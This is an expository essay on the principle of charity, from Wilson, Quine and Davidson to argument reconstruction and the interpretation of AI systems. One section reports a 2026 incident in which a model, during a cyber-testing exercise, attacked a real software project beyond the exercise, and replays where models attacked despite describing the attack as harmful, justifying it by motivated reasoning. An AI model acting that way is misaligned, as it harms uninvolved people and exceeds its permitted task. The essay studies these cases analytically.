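# The principle of charity: from Davidson's radical interpretation to steelmanning

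## How an interpreter works out what a stranger means: Wilson, Quine and Davidson

The principle of charity is the rule that an interpreter should, where possible, read what other people say as largely true and rational. The philosopher N. L. Wilson named it in 1959, W. V. Quine took it up a year later, and Donald Davidson (1917–2003) built a theory of language around it. The name now covers three practices. The first is interpreting a speaker's words, where charity is a condition on working out what they mean at all. The second is restating arguments and texts, which Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, describes as taking an argument to offer stronger reasons rather than weaker ones where the wording and background make that plausible. The third is steelmanning, which means answering the best version of an opponent's whole position that one can build, whether or not the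 opponent ever gave it.

Argumentation theorists borrowed the principle of charity from the philosophy of language, and Marcin Lewiński calls it a "loan-concept". Davidson's reasons for the principle do not automatically carry over to argumentation, because they concern an interpreter who does not yet understand anything she hears, whereas someone assessing a newspaper column already understands the language.

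### Wilson's rule for names

Wilson wanted to know how words connect to things, and he explored the question through a puzzle that Siantonas (2023) reconstructs in detail. A man called Charles uses the name "Caesar" in exactly five assertions. Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar) and was married to Boadicea. We understand the rest of Charles's vocabulary but know no Roman history. Wilson has us work out whom Charles means by checking every individual in the universe against the five assertions.

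Nobody fits all five of Charles's statements. Julius Caesar fits four, and Boadicea's real husband fits one. Under Wilson's rule, the name refers to whoever makes the most of them true, so "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar. Charles is therefore wrong about Caesar's marriage, which is possible only because the other four statements establish whom he is talking about.

In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) insists that, for Wilson, satisfying most of the statements is what makes someone the referent of a name. The rule is therefore more than a guide to guessing a referent that something else has already fixed. Such a guide could have exceptions, but a single case in which Wilson's rule picks the wrong person is a counterexample to it.

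Wilson never defended the rule directly, but Siantonas offers two defences on his behalf. The first is that Charles's use of the name may give it its meaning, so that the referent is the best available fit with that use. The second is that Charles's assertions may work like stipulations ("let 'Caesar' refer to whoever conquered Gaul"), so that the referent is whoever satisfies most of them. Both defences assume that the meanings of the other words are already settled, and both ignore how Charles came by his statements. He might have memorised eight sentences about Caesar in his youth, half of them false, and then happened to forget most of the false ones, but the rule would count the remaining statements in the same way.

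Saul Kripke supplied the counterexample. In his story, the only thing most people believe about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a famous theorem of mathematical logic, but Gödel in fact stole the proof from an unknown man named Schmidt. Their belief is true of Schmidt and not of Gödel, so Wilson's count picks Schmidt as the person they mean by "Gödel". But they are talking about Gödel, and they are wrong that he proved the theorem. The usual moral, as Jackman reports it, is that a name refers to whoever its use traces back to, whatever its users believe about him.

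Jackman thinks the rule can survive if it weighs a speaker's commitments instead of simply counting true statements. Commitments are a wider class that includes tacit assumptions and the consequences of what the speaker believes. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker, on learning that one of the two is false, would keep the first and drop the second. He also applies the rule to a whole language at once, since a choice that suits one name may cause problems for sentences elsewhere.

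The Gödel case looks less damaging to that version of the rule. An ordinary speaker who learns of the theft will say that Gödel never proved the theorem, not that Gödel turns out to be Schmidt. Her commitment to using the name for the man other people use it for evidently outweighs her one piece of information about him, so the weighted rule picks Gödel. But this defence relies on a commitment about how other people use the name, which is close to what Kripke's followers wanted to replace the rule with.

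### Quine and the unknown language

Wilson's interpreter understands everything except one name, but in *Word and Object* (1960) Quine imagined a field linguist who starts with no knowledge of the language at all. The language has no known relatives, and she has no dictionary or bilingual guide, so she must write a translation manual from what she can observe. Quine called this radical translation.

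In Quine's thought experiment, a linguist hears a local speaker call out "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She guesses that it means "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said herself. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, she has already worked out that "Evet" signals assent and "York" dissent, so she can test her guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. The speaker answers "Evet" when she points to a second rabbit of a different colour, and "York" when an owl is in view. If the same stimulations prompt him to assent to "Gavagai" and her to assent to "Lo, a rabbit", the two sentences have what Quine called the same stimulus meaning, and she can keep the translation.

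Charity comes in when the linguist moves from words like "rabbit" to the small words that build sentences out of other sentences. A word is a good candidate for "not" if adding it to a sentence always turns assent into dissent, and for "and" if speakers accept the compound when they accept both halves and reject it when they reject either. If her draft manual has the whole tribe assenting to contradictions, either the speakers are very bad at logic or she has mistranslated a word. Quine's maxim is that startlingly false assertions are "likely to turn on hidden differences of language", because "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Siantonas compares this to David Hume's argument about miracles, in which one weighs the chance that the miracle happened against the chance that the testimony is false and accepts whichever is more likely.

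Quine's maxim is about likelihood, so it applies to silly beliefs but not to ordinary errors. A tribe could be quite wrong about the origin of the stars without giving the linguist any reason to doubt her translation manual, but she should doubt a manual on which its members mistake night for day. Jackman complains that Quine thereby turned Wilson's account of what fixes reference into common-sense advice about detecting it. That is a fair description of the 1960 maxim. Ten years later, in *Philosophy of Logic*, Quine went beyond advice when he wrote that translators build their own logic into the manual, but his slogan there was "Save the obvious", which leaves out most of what people believe.

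Charity also leaves some choices between translations unsettled. A second linguist might translate "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there is also, say, an ear attached to one. Every "Evet" and "Yok" fits his manual as well as hers. The speaker's assertions are all true on both manuals, so a preference for true assertions doesn't help choose between them. Quine concluded that no fact settles which manual is right.

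### Davidson's argument

Davidson had been Quine's student. He kept the scene and changed the task. A translator pairs the stranger's sentences with sentences of another language, and one could do that without understanding either language. Davidson wanted an interpreter who ends up knowing what the stranger's sentences say about the world, and he called her task radical interpretation. Her goal is a theory that yields, for every sentence of the language, the conditions under which it is true. Davidson took the form of such a theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. Its products are known as T-sentences, and here is one:

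> "Gavagai" is true when *x* says it at *t* if and only if a rabbit is visible to *x* at *t*.

The left side mentions a sentence of the stranger's language, and the right side uses the interpreter's own words to describe a state of affairs. A complete theory would derive infinitely many sentences of this form from a finite set of rules about words and how they combine, because speakers with finite minds understand sentences they have never heard.

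Getting from observation to T-sentences is the hard part. Davidson lets the interpreter start with one piece of knowledge about the speaker's psychology. She can tell when the speaker holds a sentence true (accepts it as true) before she knows what it means. His argument for charity starts from this assumption.

1. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on what the sentence means and on what he believes. Davidson called holding true a "vector of two forces".
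2. The interpreter observes only the holding true. She has no separate view of the meaning or of the belief.
3. If she knew the meaning she could infer the belief, and if she knew the belief she could infer the meaning. She knows neither, so she must fix one in order to solve for the other.
4. She has no independent handle on the meanings. She does have one on beliefs about the surroundings, because she can see the surroundings for herself.
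5. So she assumes that the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are largely true, and works out the meanings from there.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates the procedure with the sentence "Gavagai". The interpreter notes that a speaker holds the sentence true at noon on Saturday, when a rabbit is visible to him. After enough observations of this kind, she generalises that speakers of this language hold "Gavagai" true when, and only when, a rabbit is visible to them. To get from this regularity in speakers' attitudes to a T-sentence, which states when "Gavagai" is true, she must assume that people are generally right about what is in front of them.

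"Generally" matters here. Siantonas describes a German speaker, Kurt, who says "Es regnet" when it is raining. One cloudy day some people say it while standing well back from a window with condensation running down it, and Kurt, who is right beside the window, objects. An interpreter bent on making every assertion true would have to let "Es regnet" cover condensation as well as rain. It is more sensible to keep the simple meaning and put the others down as making an understandable mistake. Davidson came to speak of optimising agreement with the speaker, having earlier spoken of maximising it. Even "agreement" is misleading, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the interpreter should attribute beliefs she considers false whenever what she knows about the speaker makes that the more reasonable course. (Richard Grandy's rival principle of humanity makes this the whole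 rule: attribute what you would believe in the other person's circumstances, mistakes included.)

The interpreter repeats this procedure many times. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes it, she uses provisional meanings to test her first guesses about the speaker's beliefs, then uses the corrected beliefs to improve the meanings, and continues until both are stable. She may have to give up any particular attribution along the way, but she must keep the general assumption, since every correction depends on it. She may still end up with more than one theory that fits everything the speaker does. Davidson, who worried about this less than Quine did, compared rival theories to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

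### Coherence and Correspondence

In his later work Davidson distinguished two parts of the principle. The Principle of Coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely consistent and rational. The Principle of Correspondence requires her to find his beliefs about the surroundings largely true. The numbered argument supports Correspondence, while Coherence rests on what it takes to have beliefs at all.

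Kirk Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, gives the example of believing that there is a gun in the desk drawer. Having that belief requires having others, such as that guns fire bullets, that desks are solid, and that drawers open and have space inside them. If someone lacks enough of these, it is unclear whether the belief is about a gun at all. Action works similarly, since to see someone as stepping on the brakes for a reason is to see him as wanting to stop the car and believing that the brakes will stop it. An interpreter who finds no such pattern in a creature's behaviour has no grounds for crediting it with any beliefs, even irrational ones.

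A speaker could satisfy Coherence and still be wrong about nearly everything around him. Descartes imagined a demon that feeds a thinker false appearances, and philosophers have traditionally supposed that the victim could still reason perfectly well. If Correspondence holds for all speakers, no speaker can be in that position. Correspondence is a much bolder claim than Coherence, and Davidson's wording of it varied. Sometimes he wrote that speakers largely agree with their interpreters, and sometimes that the sentences they hold true are mostly true. Ludwig points out that neither version gives the interpreter a way into the circle of belief and meaning. The interpreter needs speakers' beliefs about their environment to be mostly true, because then a belief that comes and goes with rabbits is probably about rabbits.

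Davidson sometimes extended the demand for truth well beyond beliefs about rabbits. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he suggested that nobody had ever really believed the earth to be flat, because a person so mistaken may not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas answers that Aristotle argued against people who held this view, and named Anaximenes, Anaxagoras and Democritus among them. Before anyone had compared the stars visible from distant places, the view was not unreasonable. Siantonas has the stronger argument, but it does limited damage to Correspondence. Nobody can see the shape of the earth by looking around, and Correspondence applies mainly to things that people can see that way, such as rain.

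Davidson told the philosopher Ernie Lepore in an interview that "charity" was a misnomer, because the principle states a condition on understanding people at all and has nothing to do with kindness. (He sometimes called it "rational accommodation" instead.) A radical interpreter has no alternative to the principle, because without some assumption about what the speaker believes, the fact that he holds a sentence true is not evidence for any particular meaning. Charity in the everyday sense is optional, since a reader who refuses to be generous to a bad argument still understands every sentence in it. Davidson's argument that charity is necessary therefore does not apply to her.

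### Ludwig's objection

Davidson's argument shows that the radical interpreter needs Correspondence, but not yet that Correspondence is true. Ludwig compares this gap with Hume's problem of induction. Reasoning from past to future requires nature to be uniform, but that does not make it uniform, and all the evidence that it is comes from the past. Likewise, an interpreter might point out that the strangers she has interpreted so far had mostly true beliefs, but she interpreted them by assuming as much. To avoid this circularity, Davidson has to know, in advance of any experience, that radical interpretation can succeed with every speaker. If it can, and it can succeed only where Correspondence holds, then Correspondence holds.

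He bases this on the claim that language is by nature a means of communication. People can learn what others mean only from evidence open to both sides, so "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language". Ludwig accepts this but denies that it is enough. For a language to be a means of communication, someone must be able to understand its speakers in favourable conditions, where the interpreter has mostly true beliefs, can express much the same things in her own language, and meets a speaker who sees the surroundings much as she does. But correspondence requires that any possible speaker could correctly interpret any other in any circumstances. If all the members of a community suffered from the same systematic illusion, they could talk to one another without difficulty, but a visitor free of it would match their words to what is really there and misinterpret them.

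Ludwig adds that none of this makes strangers unintelligible. Real interpreters know that the people they meet are human beings with similar bodies and surroundings, so they can make a fair guess at what those people are thinking. The radical interpreter has to set that knowledge aside. It makes it plausible that human strangers are generally reliable, but it does not show what any speaker, human or not, must be like.

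The best reply open to Davidson turns from interpreting a language to acquiring one. In his later essays he described a triangle made up of a child, a teacher and an object they both react to. The teacher says "rabbit" when a rabbit appears, the child reacts to the rabbit and to the teacher, and the word attaches to the rabbit because the rabbit is the common cause of their reactions. Davidson held that without shared reactions to a shared world, thought and speech would have no particular content. If so, every speaker must once have been in Ludwig's favourable conditions to have a language at all. The deluded community also becomes harder to describe. If only rabbits prompted a word while its users were learning it, we need an explanation of how it came to mean whatever they wrongly suppose is there, and the visitor who writes down "rabbit" may be right after all.

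This is a serious answer, but it does not establish everything Davidson wanted. Suppose a woman learned her words among real rabbits, and Descartes's demon began deceiving her last week. Her words keep their meanings, but most of her beliefs about her surroundings are now false, and an interpreter who matched what she says today to its causes today would misread her. An interpreter could also fail by sorting things differently from the speaker, because he could then look straight at the common cause and miss it. Davidson himself held that teacher and child must sort things in much the same way before any teaching can begin. The triangle therefore supports Correspondence only for speakers who learned their words in a shared world and still live in it, with interpreters who resemble them closely enough. That covers almost any stranger a field linguist will meet. For a mind with very different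 senses or a very different history, the interpreter would have to argue for the assumption case by case.

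## How much truth and reason to expect from a mind, human or artificial

Davidson let his interpreter attribute false beliefs when a speaker's situation explained them, but the interpreter still assumed by default that beliefs were true. Richard Grandy thought this misplaced the emphasis. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), he imagined that Paul has just arrived at a party and remarks that "the man with a martini" is a philosopher. A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he is not a philosopher. The only guest with an actual martini is out of sight in the garden, and he happens to be a philosopher.

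An interpreter who tries to make Paul's beliefs true should credit him with a true belief about the guest in the garden. But Paul has never seen that guest and has no reason to say anything about him. He has mistaken water for a martini, as anyone in his place might, and he is wrong about the man in front of him. One can still hold that his sentence, taken literally, is true of the man in the garden, but the question is what Paul believes. An interpreter has to explain a belief that is true by luck just as much as a false one, and here she can explain only the false one. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, which generalises from such cases, an interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that she would have in the other person's circumstances.

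David Lewis reached a similar view in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), a reply to Davidson that lists six constraints on interpreting a man called Karl. Karl should have the beliefs and desires that he ought to have, given his evidence and upbringing, and they should give him good reasons for what he does. He should generally be truthful in his language, and his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. The rules that give his sentences their meanings should be finite and reasonably simple, and his beliefs should have the same content whether we state them in his language or in ours. Lewis used the name "charity" only for the constraint about what Karl ought to believe and desire. An interpreter following that constraint would attribute false beliefs to Karl if his evidence had misled him.

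Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), proposed that interpreters should maximise knowledge instead of truth. Paul has had no contact with the guest in the garden, so even a true belief about him would not be knowledge and would not support the interpretation. If Paul's thoughts are about the man in view, he at least knows that the man is standing there with a glass. The proposal also fits Kripke's story about Gödel, since people who have picked up Gödel's name can know a few things about him but know nothing about Schmidt.

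### Four cards

Paul goes wrong because his evidence is poor. Bad reasoning is a harder test for charity, because the person has everything needed to get the answer right. Ludwig discusses a well-known example from psychology, the selection task. Four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Subjects must turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule, so the right choice is E and 4. Many college students turn over E and 5 instead.

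An interpreter can try to explain away the mistake by supposing that the students understood the rule differently. Ludwig imagines a card sharp who tells us that a card with a certain mark on its back is an ace. We take him to mean also that every ace has the mark, since otherwise the tip would be of little use. Students who read the experimenter's rule as working in both directions have a reason to check the 5. But if odd numbers must also go with vowels, any of the four cards could break the rule, so a student should turn over all of them. Choosing just E and 5 is therefore a mistake on either reading. Ludwig attributes the failure to check the 4 to inattention and to our habit of reasoning forwards from an "if" but not backwards. He adds that students understand the mistake once it is explained.

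Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett worried that interpreters would explain away real errors. In "Rationality and Charity" (1983), they compared principles of charity of different strengths, from a warning against assuming in advance that people are irrational to a ban on ever interpreting them that way. They argued that strong versions would stop psychologists from understanding how people reason and from helping them reason better. They supported a moderate version, which allows interpreters to judge people irrational if they have an empirically supported account of what those people are doing instead of reasoning correctly. The selection task comes close to meeting that standard, because the hypothesis that people turn over the cards the rule mentions predicts the choice of E and 5.

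In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that no finite mind could draw every consequence of its beliefs or make them all consistent. Checking just 138 unrelated beliefs for consistency with a truth table would take longer than the universe has existed, even if each line took only as long as light takes to cross a proton. Cherniak concluded that a believer must make some of the inferences its beliefs support, but need not make all of them. He also imagined people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Stephen Stich used this case in 1990 to argue that there is no fixed set of inferences that every thinker must accept.

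Ludwig doubts that such people are possible, because the inferences they supposedly find easy involve our concepts. We would hardly credit someone with the concept of "and" if he could not see that "it is cold and wet" implies "it is wet". Ludwig's main reply is that we can identify errors only in someone whose behaviour is largely rational. An experimenter who marks a student's choice as wrong must already assume that the student understood the instructions, wanted to solve the puzzle, and believed that turning a card over would show its other side. Following Ernest Sosa, Ludwig compares calling people irrational because they fall short of some high standard to saying that they cannot see because their eyesight is not superhuman.

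This is a good argument against the idea that someone could be completely irrational. But it gives no reason to explain away a particular error once the background is in place, so Thagard and Nisbett could accept all of it.

### Interpreting AI systems

Grandy's principle relies on the interpreter resembling the person she interprets. She can ask what she would believe at Paul's party because, like Paul, she can see and has been to parties. An AI system resembles her much less, but she can examine its internal workings far more thoroughly than Paul's.

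Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of interpretation by the facts they start from. Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour alone. Lewis's interpreter works from all the physical facts about a person, including what happens in the brain. An interpreter of an AI system can work from computational facts, such as a neural network's structure, its trained weights, and its activity as it processes an input.

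Chalmers proposes using such facts for "thought logging", or building a second system that keeps a running list of the first system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In his example of a chess program, the log would record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A log must distinguish goals from beliefs, because a system that expects a war is very different from one that wants it. A complete log is impossible if a system has infinitely many beliefs, so Chalmers would settle for the active or most important ones.

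He thinks the work could take decades, and an experiment he describes shows the limits of existing methods. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, as one would expect if it believed the tower was there. But when the researchers gave it the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. It is hard to say whether a system that makes only some of the usual inferences has the belief.

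Interpretationists think that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour is best interpreted by attributing them, so an interpreter can attribute them without looking inside the system. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this view to software characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character combines a language model with a memory file and uses both to plan its day. One began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Without the party as a goal, little would connect these conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is true. A thermostat's behaviour can be interpreted this way too, but Daniel Dennett, a leading interpretationist, required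 the attribution to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious and judge the evidence inconclusive. They find it natural to attribute beliefs to coding agents, which break a large job into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. But they raise three complications: users set these agents' goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and training gives the agents a patchwork of tendencies that depends heavily on how a prompt is worded.

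The complication about goals seems weak, since employees also take many of their goals from other people. The one about memory does not apply to Smallville's characters, whose files carry over from day to day. The patchwork is a more serious complication, because an interpretationist needs a reasonably stable pattern to interpret. Fluent text can also make a pattern look more human than it is. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The ease with which people attribute beliefs to a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that the attribution is the best explanation, though this does not refute interpretationism.

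Experiments at Google DeepMind show how much a prompt can change a model's behavior. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini in its opening instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. They then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity without strong contrary evidence or prompts like those used to bypass a model's safeguards. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. When prompts gave Gemini openly dramatic roles, such as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, a single request to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its real identity.

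Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the dramatic prompts led it to play a part. An interpreter following Grandy could call the Qwen belief an explicable error, because nothing else in the conversation showed which model was running. She could not safely assume that a belief Gemini expresses in one conversation persists in another.

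### One behaviour, three sets of goals

Even if an agent always acted the same way in the same situation, its behaviour would fit too many interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for working out what someone wants from what they do. They split an agent into a reward function, which scores each possible action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into choices. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it, much as Davidson's interpreter had to infer both belief and meaning.

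Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever it rains and leaves it at home whenever it is dry. Let *R* be the reward function that gives 1 to what she does in each situation and 0 to anything else. Three quite different agents would behave exactly as she does.

| Agent | Scores | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | *R*: 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest score |
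| Anti-rational | Minus *R*: −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| No goal | 0 for every action | Follows the umbrella rule whatever the scores |

More observation cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Any reward function fits the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. A machine that tried to serve the woman by guessing her goals could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

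Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which account is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. All three agents in the table do well, because a short program can construct each from the behaviour itself. A realistic account of the woman, in which she dislikes getting wet, is forgetful and trusts bad forecasts, needs a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the goals in that account adds almost nothing to its length, so we cannot use simplicity to determine even whether she likes or dislikes getting wet. The measure depends on the choice of programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable one. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about goals or planning that they cannot derive from observation.

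The principle of charity, applied to an agent's mind, is an assumption of this kind. Coherence requires the agent to be largely rational, which excludes the anti-rational agent and the agent with no goal. It still allows the rational agent with goal *R*, who wants to do exactly what she does and so never makes a mistake. On that reading, the student who turned over E and 5 wanted to turn over those cards. To find an error, the interpreter must also limit which desires she attributes. Lewis and Grandy both do this by appealing to the desires that someone ought to have or that we would have ourselves. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this sort. It is much less clear which desires an interpreter should expect of an AI system.

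Looking inside a system would help to some extent, since an agent that merely follows a fixed rule might contain nothing that works like a score. But thought logging would also need some charity. Suppose an interpreter found that a system's actions always minimized some number inside it. She would call the number a cost, not a reward that the system perversely avoids, because she assumes that systems generally pursue what they want. Chalmers describes a common principle of this form, on which a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

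### The attack on a real project

These questions became practical in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and in 9 of 43 runs the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a real software project whose maintainer had no connection with the test, while its written reasoning treated the people involved as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

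Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a sealed simulation. They took the summary of past work that the model relied on to continue its task and inserted up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. When asked, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds once the summary contained about four additions. When left to carry on, it still attacked in every sample with all sixteen. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 samples out of 25. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they described the attack as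 harmful.

An interpreter who follows Davidson would credit the model with believing that the maintainer is real, based on the information in the sixteen-addition summary and the model's answers. She must then attribute to the model a desire that makes the attack reasonable, and the obvious one is to complete the task even at the maintainer's expense. This reading attributes the most truth and reason to the model, but it is also the most damning.

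Grandy's principle gives a milder reading of the original run. Much of what the model met there really was simulated, so someone in its position might have assumed that the maintainer was too. On this reading, the model wanted to solve the exercise and made an explicable error. The error is harder to explain once sixteen pieces of information count against it, unless the model believes the maintainer is simulated because it wants to finish the job, as sometimes happens with people. Järviniemi and colleagues favour this kind of hypothesis, which they call "motivated reasoning". They listed fifteen types of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants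 too. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

Lewis's constraints conflict in this case. Given the evidence in the edited summary, the model ought to believe that the maintainer is real, and its answers express that belief. But the attack does not make sense given the desires its developers presumably meant it to have. Williamson's proposal favours the answers, at least for the original setting, because the model could not have *known* that a real maintainer was simulated. The replays complicate this, much like Grandy's party example. Everyone in them was simulated, so the belief that they were would have been true, but only by luck if the model held it solely for the bad reasons it gave.

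The replays also give some evidence for choosing between these readings. If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, information that changed its answers should have made it attack less often. That information did not reduce the attacks, but an explicit instruction made a large difference. The model's conduct therefore seems to have depended more on what its instructions allowed than on whether anyone would get hurt, which counts against the simple explanation that it made an innocent mistake.

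The model's answers do not establish that it knew what it was doing. That inference assumes it held the same belief while attacking, which the experiments with Gemini make doubtful. In many of the attacks, across the models tested, the written reasoning never considered harm to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training against harmful behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lack the details of Anthropic's training needed to check this. They advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. Evaluators can do this without first determining what the model believed.

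## Reading arguments and texts charitably

Suppose a resident writes to her local newspaper, "The council should close the swimming pool, because it loses money." Her neighbours understand every word and have no reason to doubt that she believes what she wrote, but they may disagree about what her argument is, because she has not explained why a pool that loses money should close. Charity here is a policy for choosing among the readings her words allow.

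Davidson's argument does not cover a policy of reading arguments charitably, so the policy needs its own justification. The philosopher Trudy Govier wrote in 1987 that readers who reject it would be charged with doing something "unethical, imprudent, or epistemically inefficient". Readers of arguments also have a different task from Davidson's interpreter, who attributes beliefs. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), holds that people who analyse arguments should attribute commitments, which are claims that a speaker has publicly taken on and may have to defend.

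### A missing premise

The resident's reason supports her conclusion only if something connects losing money with closing. Three premises would do this to different degrees.

| Premise supplied | Is it believable? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: losing money is one reason to close a facility | Yes | No, because other reasons may outweigh it |
| Moderate: the council should close a leisure facility that loses money unless there is a good reason to keep it | Arguably | Yes, unless someone gives such a reason |
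| Strong: the council should close everything that loses money | No, since it would have to close the library too | Yes |

A hostile reader will supply the strong premise and then ask about the library. The weak premise is almost impossible to deny, but with it the resident has hardly any argument. With the moderate premise, she has an argument worth discussing, and nothing she wrote counts against reading her that way.

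Lewiński finds a similar trade-off in "Don't trust him, he's a liar". If "liar" means anyone who has ever lied, the premise is easy to prove but gives little reason for distrust. The argument is much better if the word means someone who lies habitually, though the premise then needs more evidence. Choosing the reading that makes the premise easiest to prove can therefore weaken the argument.

A generous reader of the letter might also add that few people use the pool and that the savings would keep a care home open. This argument is stronger, but it is no longer the resident's, because hers doesn't depend on either addition. If the pool turned out to be crowded every day, she could still argue that it should close because it loses money. She does, however, need the assumption that loss-making facilities should normally close, because without it nothing would connect her reason to her conclusion.

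### How much repair to allow

Michael Scriven's textbook *Reasoning* (1976) gives the classic classroom version of the principle. Scriven told students to "make the best, rather than the worst, possible interpretation" of an argument, even if that meant slightly rewording it. He thought this was only fair, and practical, since an author can easily reword a claim to escape a petty objection. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair's *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), another influential textbook, also encouraged students to give the arguer the benefit of the doubt.

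By 1981 Johnson thought that Scriven had gone too far. He objected to critics quietly removing bad reasoning because it is obviously bad: "This is not charity; it is welfare!" A critic who does this is constructing an argument instead of assessing one. Johnson proposed reserving charity for fully expressed arguments from serious people on serious matters. That would prevent readers from inventing premises, but it would also exclude the letter about the pool and most other arguments that students find hard to interpret.

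Douglas Walton and Chris Reed also worried that a charitable reader who fills in a missing premise may attribute to the arguer a claim they never accepted, which is a kind of straw man even if the claim is flattering.

Govier's "moderate charity" deals with this better than Johnson's restriction. She wanted readers to begin with ordinary careful reading, which includes noticing irony, qualifications and context. Only if several readings remain equally well supported should they choose the one with the most plausible argument. Readers presume that people who argue are trying to make sensible, well-supported claims, but not that those people succeed. On this approach, readers of the letter should supply the moderate premise and leave out the care home. If the resident had added that every public service must pay its way, readers would have to attribute the strong premise, however bad, to her.

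### When two people are arguing

Lewiński's own objection is that most arguments have an opponent. He imagines graduate students talking on a Monday about a sold-out concert. One says the weekend wasn't bad, because "some of us managed to get a ticket". His friend asks how many people got one, and whether it was just him.

If only the speaker got in, his premise is true only if "some" means "at least one", as it does in logic. In ordinary conversation, Lewiński says, "some" suggests more than two people. An analyst who charitably adopts the logical sense makes the speaker's premise true but makes his friend's reasonable challenge look like a quibble. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity, because an analyst who is charitable to one side easily becomes uncharitable to the other.

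Lewiński concludes that the two people arguing have no general duty to be charitable. A critic tests a claim by attacking it where it looks weakest, as a chess player does, while keeping to the rules. Only an outside analyst should apply the principle, and only to doubts she cannot resolve otherwise. Even then, she should favour only the defender of a claim in what Lewiński calls constructive contexts, and only the critic in critical ones.

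The paradox is less troubling for Govier's version than for Scriven's. The students' conversation gives the analyst good reason to read "some" in its ordinary sense, so careful reading settles the word's meaning without any appeal to charity. Lewiński's problem remains for phrases whose meaning is unclear even in context.

Live conversation offers another solution, because the listener can ask. Pruś and Sikora (2023), in *The Dialectical Principle of Charity*, base a procedure for critical discussion on a rule that Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, wrote in the sixteenth century. Loyola's rule has four steps:

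1. Be readier to find an acceptable meaning in what the other person says than to condemn it.
2. If you cannot find one, ask how he means it.
3. If he means it in a way that is wrong, correct him kindly.
4. If that is not enough, try every other suitable way of bringing him to a sound understanding.

The second step lets the speaker correct the reading. For example, someone could ask the resident whether she thinks every public service should cover its own costs. Pruś and Sikora want their steps to ensure that participants understand each other and that no cognitive bias misleads them. *Debata krakoska* (Pruś, 2026) describes a debate format, under development in Poland since 2020, that builds on the same principle.

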